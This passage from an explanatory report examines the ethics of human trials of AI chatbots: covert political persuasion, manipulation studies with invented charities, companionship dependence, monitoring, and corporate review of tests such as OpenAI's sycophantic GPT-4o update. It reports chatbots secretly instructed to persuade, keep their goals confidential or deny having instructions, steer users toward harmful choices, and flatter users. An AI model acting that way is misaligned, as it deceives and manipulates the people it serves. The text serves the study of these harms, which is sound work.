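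Concealing the chatbot's goal is more serious because it changes what people think they are doing. Someone who believes they are getting neutral help has little reason to argue back or look up opposing views. Researchers conceal the goal to reproduce those conditions, since a company that biased its chatbot wouldn't tell its users.

Concealment becomes lying if a chatbot denies having instructions when someone asks whether it has an agenda. Velez and colleagues report that the default model in their basic income trial kept its instructions confidential when they tested it with such questions. A chatbot can do this by declining to discuss its instructions or by denying that it has any. Researchers can forbid the denial, though a refusal to discuss the instructions may make people suspicious.

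Telling participants something false gives researchers the most control, because they can invent whatever situation the experiment needs. It also leaves participants with false beliefs that the researchers have to correct.

### Charities, funds and supplements that did not exist

In Google DeepMind's manipulation trials, Akbulut and colleagues misled participants in the policy experiments into believing that local civic groups were partners in the research. They falsely told those in the finance and health experiments that they were testing a new AI platform. The team also invented the charities, funds and supplements, and never ran the "Historical Market Replay" on which people could stake an extra bonus. In the policy experiments, the team barred people from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look the charities up.

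These falsehoods protected people in one respect. The team considers it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, and nobody could take the supplement because it didn't exist. In the British and American finance experiments, people who invested their extra bonus believed they could lose at most 50 pence or 50 cents.

Giving participants' choices real outcomes is more honest, but those outcomes are harder to undo. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the petitions and charities were genuine, although the chatbots were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. About 14,400 responses came from people who had a persuasive conversation, and the measured effects imply roughly 2,400 extra signatures. The researchers debriefed everyone afterwards, but they had not stored the names, so anyone who then regretted signing would have had to contact the organisation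 behind the petition.

Invented outcomes also make a study's results weaker evidence of how people behave in ordinary life. The DeepMind participants could not search for a charity they had doubts about, as they could have outside the study. People who take part in many paid studies may also learn to expect fake charities, in which case their donations are poor evidence of what they would do with a real one.

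DeepMind debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. This is more thorough than a page of text that people can click past, and it should be enough to correct a belief that the fake charity was real. Its effect on political opinions is less clear. The policies were real, such as work requirements for Medicaid (US public health insurance for people on low incomes) and police use of live facial recognition. Someone who changed their mind may have heard sound arguments as well as appeals to fear, and learning that the charity was fake gives them no reason to change it back. The team last measured opinions before the debriefing, so the trials don't show whether people returned to their original views.

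### A general warning about persuasion

Velez and colleagues told volunteers how long the study would last, what it paid, how to get started, and that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers did not say that the chatbot itself might do the persuading, on what subject, or for which side. The covert chatbot's extra instructions appeared under the heading "Private confidential goals".

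Velez and colleagues do not describe a debriefing. If there was none, the researchers never told people in the covert group that their assistant had been arguing against their own view. Debriefing would have mattered even if an effect of 0.034 SD left almost nothing to correct, because it also lets people know how researchers have used their trust. There was more to correct after the single open conversation, which moved people ten times as far and came at the very end of the study.

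### Does weeks of hidden persuasion count as a "benign" intervention?

Review boards at Yale and Columbia found the basic income trial exempt. Most US federal rules on human research, including the five conditions for waiving consent, do not apply to exempt studies.

Velez and colleagues do not say which exemption the boards used. It was most likely the one for benign behavioural interventions, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), since the exemption for surveys and interviews doesn't cover studies that intervene in what people experience. The universities may also have applied their own policies. According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the federal rules cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, but a private funder paid for this trial.

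Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* reproduces the exemption's conditions. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions, and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. If researchers mislead people about the study's nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if those people agreed beforehand to take part, knowing they would be unaware of its purposes or misled about them.

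*Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), by the federal advisory committee SACHRP, explains that a review board can add little protection when the risk is low and participants' advance agreement respects their autonomy. For the basic income trial, the difficult questions are whether the intervention was brief and whether participants had agreed to the concealment.

Universities interpret "brief" differently. The University of Missouri–St. Louis's *Benign Behavioral Interventions Guidance* follows the committee in limiting the intervention to a few minutes or hours on a single day. A research ethics official quoted by the trade journalist Melinda Young interprets it as "maybe a few hours — not over weeks, months, or years". An eight-week intervention is too long under either interpretation.

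The University of Oregon's *HRP 001a SOP Definitions Exempt* (2024) is more lenient, allowing several sessions if they total no more than a few hours. Participants who were shown the covert chatbot's arguments read about 150 words of them over the eight weeks, which takes less than a minute. Velez and colleagues also compare the effect on opinion to that of a campaign advertisement, which people encounter all the time without anyone's approval.

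This defence has two problems. First, the Oregon policy also requires the whole activity to be brief if researchers can't easily separate the intervention from the data collection. Here the conversations were both the treatment and a source of data. The team paid for ten a week, and at five minutes each, eight weeks of conversations would take more than six hours. Second, a board has to decide before the study starts, when the team expected nearly everyone to come across the covert argument. The team learned only from the results that the dose was small, so that can't have been the reason for the exemption.

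Whether people agreed to the concealment is just as debatable. Anyone who read that they might see persuasive information knew that persuasion was part of the study, and could have declined. But they might reasonably have expected an advertisement or a slanted article, not an assistant with secret instructions to oppose their opinion. People can also expect persuasion without knowing that the researchers will hide what the study is about. Brigham Young University's policy *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* says deception studies are generally not exempt unless people learn in advance that deception will occur. Velez and colleagues summarise their consent form without quoting it, so its wording may have been more explicit.

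The trial was probably low-risk, but it does not fit the exemption well. A board could still have approved it under the ordinary rules, because the researchers could not have tested covert persuasion if they had told participants about it. Unlike the exemption, those rules would have required the board to consider whether participants should learn the truth afterwards.

### How disclosure changes the result

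Researchers conceal a chatbot's goal because they expect disclosure to weaken its effect, and recent experiments support that expectation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued about a political issue, usually against their own view. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 59%).

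The true reduction is less certain than that interval suggests. Without a warning, people moved 8.4 points out of 100 on average. When the team pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced this movement by 2.1 points, or only a quarter. The two methods average the experiments differently. But some of the 8.4 points may be extreme answers drifting back towards the middle, as in the conspiracy trials. A warning wouldn't prevent that drift, so it may have blocked more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

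*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a much fuller kind of disclosure. In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on subjects such as managing money, and it secretly steered them towards harmful choices. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw labels that marked manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a label showed the phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive it might serve. People with labels moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them.

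The labels may have blocked nearly all the persuasion. Much of the remaining 3.3 points could be explained by the software offering people topics on which their belief ratings were already low, since low ratings tend to rise a little by themselves. But ordinary products can't yet offer such labels. These came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, and a detector given only the conversation barely agreed with human judges. Disclosure also doesn't always help. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias felt more pressure to follow the advice.

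These results suggest that a trial with full consent may underestimate how strongly a covertly biased product would affect its real users, who would get no warning. A trial without a warning is more realistic but gives participants less say in what happens to them.

The dilemma affects some questions less than others. If a warning weakens two chatbots by about the same proportion, researchers can still find out which is more persuasive. Everyone in the basic income trial saw the same consent form, so any warning in it probably weakened both the open conversation and the covert arguments, and is unlikely to explain the tenfold gap between them. That warning was also milder than Orchinik and Rand's, and people read it weeks before the covert arguments began.

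Researchers who have already warned participants about persuasion may be able to tell them considerably more without spoiling the study. Orchinik and Rand told some participants exactly which side the chatbot would argue, and this gave no detectable protection beyond that of a general warning. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment could have missed a difference of about three points.

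### Whether debriefing works

Researchers can use a quiz to check that people understood a debriefing. They have to measure a false belief again to find out whether the debriefing removed it, and few of these trials did.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, in which a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims and left belief about six points lower than at the start. But the researchers measured this immediately, and the correction was a conversation with an AI about the person's own theory, so a standard debriefing paragraph might do much less. Pushing belief below its starting point is also harmless only when the theory is false, and on a disputed question such as basic income it would be a second round of persuasion.

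Smith and colleagues told participants afterwards that the chatbot had been trying to manipulate them, revealed its hidden motive, and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, but people who had seen no labels still rated the advice 0.34 to 0.51 SD higher than people who had seen them. This suggests that finding out afterwards does not have the same effect as finding out at the time. It does not prove that the debriefing failed, because the labels may have made the people who saw them too harsh, and the team did not ask people to rate the original belief again.

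Participants also trusted AI assistants in general less at the end of the study than at the start. Everyone had both a manipulative conversation and a debriefing, so the experiment can't show which caused the drop. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no significant effect on general trust in AI, so telling people beforehand may have fewer side effects.

Debriefing is least suited to arguments that are true but one-sided, because there is no false claim to retract. In the social media pilot for the basic income trial, the chatbot that argued for one side was also instructed not to volunteer any harms. Its overall effect had largely faded after eight weeks, but its users were still less likely than users of the balanced chatbot to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 SD. This was one of five questions in an analysis that the team had not preregistered, so the difference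 could be due to chance. If it is real, the team would have to supply the evidence that the chatbot left out, because the research on social media is too mixed for a debriefing to dismiss the belief as false.

People can also keep using a false claim in their reasoning after they accept that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The problem may be worse after a long conversation, because a general statement that some of the chatbot's claims were false doesn't tell people which ones. Researchers have the transcripts, so they could send each participant a list of the false claims from their own conversation, then measure participants' beliefs again straight away and a month later.

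### Ways to conceal less

Researchers can instead ask people to agree in advance to unspecified deception. They state on the consent form that they will withhold or misstate some details and will explain everything at the end. The exemption for benign interventions requires this, and people who dislike the idea can refuse. Those who agree may become more suspicious, but perhaps less so than if they were warned specifically about AI persuasion.

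Researchers could measure how much a more explicit consent form changes the chatbot's effect by randomly assigning the form as well as the chatbot. Some participants would read that the study hides certain details, and others that the chatbot may try to change their political views. Within each group, half would talk to a persuasive chatbot and half to a neutral one. Comparing the two effects requires about 31.4 / d² people in each of the four groups, where d is the difference between the effects in standard deviations. If the more explicit form halved an effect of 0.36 SD, the difference would be 0.18, and each group would need about 970 people. If it halved the covert effect of 0.034 SD, each group would need more than 100,000. Researchers can therefore measure this change in a survey experiment, but not in a field experiment like the one on basic income.

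Researchers could also borrow from drug trials, where patients know they might receive a placebo but not whether they do. A consent form for a trial of covert persuasion could say: "Some versions of this chatbot have instructions to argue for one side of a political issue. We will not tell you whether yours does, or what the issue is, until the study ends." This wording conceals only the person's group and the topic, and nothing in it is false. It is probably the best compromise for most trials of hidden persuasion, even though it may weaken the effect of the persuasion.

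If any warning would ruin the study, researchers can describe the whole plan, including the hidden part, to a separate group of similar people and ask whether they would agree to take part. This could reveal objections the researchers hadn't thought of. But one person can't consent for another. If 95% of the separate group had approved of the basic income trial, about 70 of the 1,422 people in its covert group would probably still have objected.

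Researchers can also let participants withdraw their data after learning the study's real purpose. This gives participants back some control, though it can't undo the experience, and they can't use it unless they are debriefed. Withdrawals can also bias the result, since the people most upset at having changed their minds may be the most likely to withdraw. If 5% of the treated group withdrew, and their opinions had moved one standard deviation (SD) further than the rest of the group's, the measured effect would fall by 0.05 SD, which is more than the entire effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how many people withdrew from each group and calculating how much the missing data could have changed the result.

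## Protecting participants from the harm being studied

Debriefing can correct a false belief, but it can't undo an attachment or a decision. In the month-long companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 800 people used the friendlier chatbots. At the estimated rate of one extra case for every 23 people, the trial itself led about 35 of them to want the chatbot more while liking it less. (That figure is very uncertain, and the pattern falls well short of clinical dependence.)

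Trials of sycophancy put real decisions at risk, because many people follow a chatbot's personal advice. A participant assigned to a flattering chatbot may act on its opinion of their boss or marriage.

### Assigning people to the suspected worse chatbot

Doctors who compare two treatments face a similar problem, and generally accept random assignment only under *equipoise*, meaning that well-informed people are uncertain which treatment is better. The companionship trial met this condition, since earlier studies had linked AI companions both to better mood and to emotional dependence. A team can be fairly sure that a friendlier chatbot will increase attachment without knowing whether it will leave people better off overall.

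Each new result reduces the uncertainty about a harm. After the experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues on willingness to apologise, a team that wanted people to discuss ongoing quarrels with a sycophantic chatbot would need a new question, such as whether the effect lasts a week. It could confirm the immediate effect with imagined disputes, which don't put real friendships at risk.

Equipoise is not enough, because researchers can be uncertain about something very dangerous. They should also keep the dose close to what people already get from ordinary products. Kirk and colleagues tested a range that included the median 2025 model's score of about 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39), but their two friendliest doses, 0.5 and 1, were above that score, and about 400 people received each. Half of the 2025 models were friendlier than the median, and apps designed for companionship probably are too,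 so 0.5 is easy to defend. The case for 1 is weaker. It created less attachment than 0.5, but the team could not have counted on that. Beforehand it had run only a smaller study in which 297 people tried doses of up to 1.5 in short conversations, which tested the quality of the replies better than their long-term effects.

The comparison with existing products is also weaker for the two-thirds of participants who had not used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. For them the trial was a new exposure, and the friendlier chatbots left people more inclined to seek AI company in future. Researchers could avoid introducing anyone to the habit by recruiting only people who already have it, but they would then learn little about new users.

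Finally, the worst harm that researchers can foresee should be mild or reversible. Short sessions help. Conversations in the companionship trial totalled at most about three hours and 20 minutes in a month. In a trial of sycophancy, the worst harm depends more on what people ask about. Agreeing with someone's taste in films does no damage, but agreeing that they should stop taking their medication could kill them. Researchers can instruct every version of the chatbot to stop flattering users when a conversation turns to medication, violence, self-harm or large sums of money. The trial will then underestimate the effects of an unrestricted chatbot, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for protecting participants.

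### What screening protects and what it hides

Researchers can also exclude the people most likely to be harmed, usually minors and people with a mental illness. The companionship trial and the 28-day ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues enrolled only adults, as did *Safety and User Experience*, a two-week trial of the mental health chatbot Woebot. These trials therefore provide no direct evidence about minors, the age group that causes the most concern. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers have used AI for companionship, and lawsuits have followed the deaths of young users.

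The first two teams' stated entry criteria do not exclude people with a mental illness. Kirk and colleagues turned away people who failed checks of attention or engagement, and Fang and colleagues required fluent English. Both samples probably included people with depression or anxiety, but a general sample may contain too few vulnerable people to show whether they respond differently.

Suppose that 5% of people are vulnerable, and that a friendlier chatbot worsens their emotional health by 0.5 SD and does nothing to anyone else. The average effect is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 SD, which fits comfortably inside the interval that the companionship trial reported for no effect. With 800 people in each group, only 40 in each would be vulnerable, and a separate analysis of them could reliably detect only effects above

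2.80 × √(2/40) ≈ 0.63 SD.

A trial that recruited only vulnerable people would need 15.7 / 0.5² ≈ 63 in each group. It would expose 63 vulnerable people to the worse chatbot and probably find the harm, whereas the general trial would expose 40 and probably miss it. Screening out those 40 would protect them during the trial, but the published result would still seem to reassure people like them.

The main argument for including vulnerable people under clinical supervision is that many of them already use chatbots with nobody watching, so a supervised trial may be safer than their ordinary use. Small studies suggest that supervision is practical. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot of a therapy chatbot in which therapists could monitor conversations, the software flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for a person to follow up, and staff checked in with students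 periodically. The pilot had no serious adverse events. The paper also cites a study of hospital inpatients that had no incidents, although that study excluded people with active psychosis.

Small chatbot studies can't rule out rare harms. When an event never happens among n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a trial of 100 people with no serious harm leaves a rate of 3% possible. The chatbots in these studies were also designed to help, and it is much harder to justify assigning a depressed person to one that researchers suspect of creating dependence.

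For people at high risk, researchers can instead test reduced use, for example by giving a daily time limit to half of a companion chatbot's existing users, so that nobody gets a chatbot that seems worse than the one they chose. The same design could work for teenagers if they agree and their parents give permission. It suits changes whose benefit is uncertain, so a company with good evidence that a feature endangers children should not leave it on for half of them.

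### Watching the conversations

The trials used quite different safeguards while people were talking to the chatbot.

| Trial | Help for participants | Monitoring | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | "Report Harm" button in every conversation, weekly information pages | Continuous welfare monitoring | People used the button only for technical faults |
| Fang and colleagues | Mental health resources in the consent form and after every survey | Daily checks for extreme use | No extreme use |
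| Therabot | On-screen button to contact a crisis line | A researcher monitored all messages | 15 safety interventions, 13 corrected replies |

A button lets participants end an upsetting conversation, but it is unlikely to reveal growing attachment, because someone becoming attached to a chatbot doesn't want to report it. Tracking how long participants use the chatbot could reveal heavy use, but not the harm that a few minutes of bad advice might do.

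Therabot's participants had the closest supervision because their symptoms required it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that when the software detected high-risk content such as suicidal thoughts, it offered a button to call 911 or contact a crisis line. Participants could also keep talking to Therabot, which would try to provide crisis support, according to CrisisTalk. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, personally monitored all the messages.

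The figures for staff interventions come from a summary by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The safety concerns included suicidal thoughts, and the inappropriate replies included medical advice. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports no adverse events in the same trial. Both accounts could be accurate, since staff may have acted in time, or participants may have expressed thoughts they already had. But someone who read only that there were no adverse events would not know how much staff had intervened, so trials should report interventions as well as adverse events.

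Reading every message takes a lot of time. About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. At 15 seconds a message, reading them takes about 110 hours. The ChatGPT trial produced more than 300,000 messages, which would take at least 1,250 hours to read at the same rate.

Larger trials therefore need software to choose which conversations staff read. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the participant. At that rate, a trial of 2,000 people would produce alerts for about 160, which a small team could review. Two hours is too long for someone in immediate danger, so the chatbot still has to offer a crisis line at once. Staff should also read a random sample of conversations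 without alerts, because the number of alerts doesn't show how many cases the software missed.

The chatbot can't be the only safeguard. Fang and colleagues later used a language model to classify the replies in their trial, and it flagged 3% to 4% of the voice chatbots' messages for overlooking a user's distress and failing to suggest contacting anyone. Some of those classifications may be wrong, and probably few of the cases were emergencies.

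Researchers also have to decide in advance how they would get help to a participant at risk. People recruited through a survey website are often anonymous, so a team may see a suicidal message without knowing who sent it or where that person is. The team could ask for an emergency contact at the start or arrange for the website to reach participants. Participants should know how soon anyone will read their messages, or they may assume that telling the chatbot is the same as telling a person.

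These protections can change the results. Kirk and colleagues sent weekly links to health information from the NHS, Britain's public health service, to people who discussed their own lives, and balanced news coverage to those who debated policy. The links may have prevented some of the harm the trial was trying to measure, and a commercial chatbot may offer neither kind. The comparison between friendly and distant chatbots remains fair because both groups received the links.

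### Keeping intimate conversations private

Monitoring means that someone reads what participants confide. In the companionship trial, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, far above their ratings for other signs of attachment. The friendlier chatbots raised this rating by 2.5 points. People assigned to personal topics were 4 points more comfortable than the policy group in the first week and 9 points by the fourth.

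The treatment can increase the risk to participants' privacy, and they agree to share their conversations before they know how much they will reveal. Researchers could ask for consent again at the end of the trial, when participants know what they have said, and delete anything participants don't want kept.

More organisations may handle the conversations than participants expect. Kirk and colleagues gave half of the chatbots a memory by having OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise users' personal facts, preferences and emotions. In the ChatGPT trial, OpenAI's researchers removed identifying details from text and audio before passing the data to MIT. This kept those details from MIT, but OpenAI had the originals. Even with names removed, the combination of an unusual illness, a job and a small town may be enough to identify someone.

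The safest approach is to keep only the scores and delete the transcripts, but then other researchers can't check whether a chatbot overlooked someone's distress. A reasonable compromise is to keep the transcripts on a secure system for a fixed period, let outside researchers run analyses there, and publish only totals.

### Stopping a trial and ending access

A team needs to set rules for stopping a trial before the trial starts, since researchers who have spent a year preparing it are poorly placed to judge whether to abandon it. The team could stop the trial for any participant who develops suicidal thoughts or becomes sharply more depressed. For the trial as a whole, an independent committee could review the results every week and stop a treatment that is clearly doing harm. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 13% with four weekly tests at the 5% threshold.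 The committee can set a stricter threshold, or accept the extra false alarms in order to catch harm early.

Weekly checks work less well for dependence. In the companionship trial, sadness about the end of the week's conversations rose mostly in the final week, when stopping would have spared participants little. Stopping also takes the chatbot away, which may be what an attached person dreads. Moving attached participants to a neutral version for a week or two may be kinder, unless the conversations are dangerous. The researchers should still analyse these participants in their original group.

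Researchers also need to pay attention to people who leave early. The ChatGPT trial enrolled 2,539 people and 981 completed it. Most of the others probably got bored or missed too many sessions, but someone upset by the chatbot could also leave without saying so. Sending everyone who leaves a short message asking why would help researchers identify those who were upset.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which a company removed or changed an AI companion, including the shutdown of an app called Soulmate and OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025. For 19 of them, the researchers used software to analyse about seven million Reddit posts and comments from the users' communities. When the change took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. If 20 posts in every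 1,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 22 would do so afterwards.

The interval for suicidal expression runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The study measured posts rather than people, so some of the increase could come from upset users posting more often. Apart from complete losses of access, the study included only changes that users had objected to, which probably makes the average look worse. People in a month-long trial have also had less time to become attached than many of these users.

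Loneliness seemed to rise more when the company offered no practical help with the change, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. The odds of a lonely post were about 49% higher than after changes with such help, after adjusting for earlier levels (interval 7% to 108%). This estimate is based on few cases, since only 8 of the 30 changes came with any help. Do and colleagues found no clear immediate benefit from advance notice, but they cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

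Researchers can plan the end of participants' access to a chatbot more easily than a company that runs out of money can. They can give the date in the consent form, remind people as it approaches and let them save their conversations. Kirk and colleagues also gave all participants reading material about relationships with AI and whether AI is conscious. This was useful because the friendlier chatbots had added about 5 points out of 100 to people's belief that AI is conscious.

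A chance to say goodbye may help participants, depending on the chatbot. Among people who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. A team could use a warmer version for the farewell once it has finished measuring. It should also contact participants again a few weeks later, which the Woebot trial did not do.

The risk is greatest for people who give up a companion they have had for years, as they would in a trial that asked heavy users to cut down. Researchers should reduce participants' use gradually, leave their accounts and conversation histories intact, and let them go back at any time without losing their payment.

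## Who reviews experiments inside AI companies

University researchers normally have to submit a trial of an AI assistant on real users to a review board, even if the board then finds it exempt. An AI company usually doesn't have to ask any board before it gives half its customers a friendlier chatbot, compares the two groups and keeps the results to itself.

### Why most product tests need no review

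The federal rules on human research, known as the Common Rule, don't usually apply when a company pays for a test of its own product, because no federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the test.

The rules also define research by its purpose, as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (HHS). According to the medical blog KevinMD (2014), Google once ran 41 experiments to find out which shade of blue made people more likely to click on ads. A company can argue that such a test only shows how to improve its own product. That argument is weaker for chatbots, because a company that learns that friendlier chatbots make people sadder to leave them has learned something general about people, whether or not it publishes the result. But a company that paid for the test itself rarely has to rely on this argument.

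Until recently, a US institution could volunteer to put all its research under the Common Rule, whoever paid for it, by ticking a box on the form in which it promises the government to follow the rules. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees these rules, announced in its *July Newsletter* (2025) that it planned to remove the box. HHS reports that the office updated the form in March 2026. The current version, OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, covers only research that federal agencies conduct or support. Institutions can still hold their other research to the same standards as internal policy, but the office won't oversee it. This probably matters most for privately funded trials at universities, since a company without federal research money had little reason to file the form.

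Some company research does need review. *Questions on regulations for process development and purchased human cells*, from WCG, a company that runs review boards, explains that the rules cover privately funded work only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it or the organisation has chosen to follow them. The FDA regulates medical devices, and a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could count as one, though the same chatbot sold as a friend probably would not, even if its users were just as depressed.

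State law can also go further than federal law. Maryland requires all research on people to follow the federal regulations, and FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* shows that this includes research the federal rules leave out. The Maryland Attorney General adds that review boards must show their minutes to anyone who asks, after removing confidential material, and that the state can go to court to stop unlawful research. The law has been in force since 2002, and any popular chatbot has users in Maryland. However, a company based in California could argue that it doesn't conduct its research in Maryland, or that an A/B test isn't research.

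*Exploring Ethics*, an article on digital health companies, notes that peer-reviewed journals typically require ethics review even where the law does not. This only affects companies that want to publish in journals, and much AI research appears at conferences, where papers report ethics review less consistently. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) looked at two large AI conferences and the papers there that used new data collected from people. About 54% of these papers at NeurIPS reported an independent ethics review, compared with 10% at AAAI. The papers came from universities as well as companies, and McKee used a language model to classify them. Some teams may also have had a review without mentioning it.

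### The Facebook mood experiment

A company that works with a university doesn't always get a review from the university's board. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) raised ethical concerns about a paper that his own journal, *PNAS*, had published weeks earlier. Adam Kramer of Facebook wrote the paper with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the study.

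The experiment ran for one week in January 2012 and involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Facebook hid a share of friends' positive posts from some people's News Feed, the page that shows friends' updates, and a share of negative posts from others'. Each emotional post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. For comparison groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in people's own updates. The table shows the change per 10,000 words.

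| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −10 (0.02 SD) | +4 (0.001 SD) |
| Negative | +6 (0.008 SD) | −7 (0.02 SD) |

These effects are tiny. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so hiding positive posts led every five people to write roughly one fewer positive word in total. The team could detect this only because each group had about 155,000 people, enough to reliably find an effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

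It's also unclear whether the experiment changed how anyone felt. The team concluded that emotions spread from person to person on Facebook, but they measured words, and people who see less good news have fewer occasions to write "congratulations". They argued that people weren't simply copying their friends, because hiding positive posts also made them write more negative words, though this was the smallest effect in the table.

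Facebook couldn't have known in advance that the effects would be small, so their size doesn't settle whether the experiment was acceptable. The stated condition for inclusion was using Facebook in English, which didn't exclude teenagers or people with depression.

The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. Cornell's board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. Yet the paper credits all three authors, including the two from Cornell, with designing the research. University researchers can therefore help design an experiment that their board never reviews, if a company runs it.

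Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that his editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main complaints from researchers and the press were that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the study.

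KevinMD points out that Facebook would have avoided this controversy if it had manipulated people's emotions only for its own purposes. It drew criticism because it asked a scientific question and published the answer. A company that learns from this will keep running such experiments but stop publishing the results.

### The review that exists now

Some companies have since set up their own committees. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which Akbulut and colleagues describe as an internal review board "chaired by independent academics", supervised the company's manipulation trials. Its work also covers tests of commercial models, since the team's first results appeared in the documents Google released with Gemini 3 Pro.

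DeepMind does not appear to have published this committee's rules or a list of its members, so outsiders can't tell how many members are employees, whether the committee can stop a study, or how often it has refused one. It is also unclear whether the committee reviews A/B tests on ordinary Gemini users. Those users need a committee's protection more than the participants in the manipulation trials, who had at least signed up for a study.

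McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, writes that Microsoft Research started an Ethics Review Program in 2013, the year before the Facebook controversy, and that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee dates from 2019. He recommends that a review body include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics, and that no member belong to the research team or stand to gain financially from the results. An outside chair helps to meet that standard, but an employee who owns shares in the company would fail it if the study could affect sales.

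OpenAI has relied on a university board for at least one trial. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes their 28-day trial as IRB-approved. It mentions no approval for the other half of the project, in which OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some users. Software analysed the conversations so that no person read them, and OpenAI kept only the resulting labels. The analysis also did not change anyone's chatbot, so it carried less risk than the trial. But OpenAI, rather than a board, seems to have decided how to protect the people whose conversations it studied.

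In a partnership like this one, a university board reviews only the study that the company chooses to run with academics. It has no authority over the tests that the company runs on its other users at the same time, and is likely to miss them.

### The GPT-4o update

One such test was OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o. No ethics board is known to have reviewed the test, and OpenAI's list of the checks it used at the time does not include such a review. The list consists of automated tests of ability and personality, chats between experienced staff and the model (which OpenAI called "vibe checks"), safety tests, and finally the A/B test.

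The test had a flaw that a reviewer might have spotted. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge whether it was better. Such ratings can favour flattery, so the test could show that the training had raised ratings, but not that higher ratings were the wrong goal.

The other checks had the same gap. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not specifically test for either. The only warning came from expert testers who felt uneasy, and the company overruled them.

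OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

A review board would probably have asked what harm the new version could do and how OpenAI would notice it. Uneasy testers could also have taken their concerns to the board, which wouldn't have been responsible for shipping the product. But a board that reviews only experiments would have had no say over the release, which reached far more people than the A/B test did. And if the board had waited for the test results, it would have seen the same encouraging ratings as everyone else.

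Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to announce even subtle updates, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new model first. OpenAI would still decide whether to release the model. Asking for volunteers is closer to informed consent than an ordinary A/B test, but it could bias the results, because people who volunteer to try new versions may be especially inclined to like them.

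### The dispute over A/B tests

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues defend this kind of testing. As *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* explains, they describe an "A/B illusion" in which people object to an experiment that compares two policies, even though they would accept either one if it applied to everyone.

A company deciding whether its chatbot should remember past conversations could give the feature to everyone or to nobody, and few users would call either choice an experiment. If it gives the feature to half of them and compares the groups, some will complain that they were treated as guinea pigs, even though they wouldn't have objected to either version if everyone had received it. The company also learns from the comparison which version is better, so in this view it is reckless to change the product for everyone without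 one.

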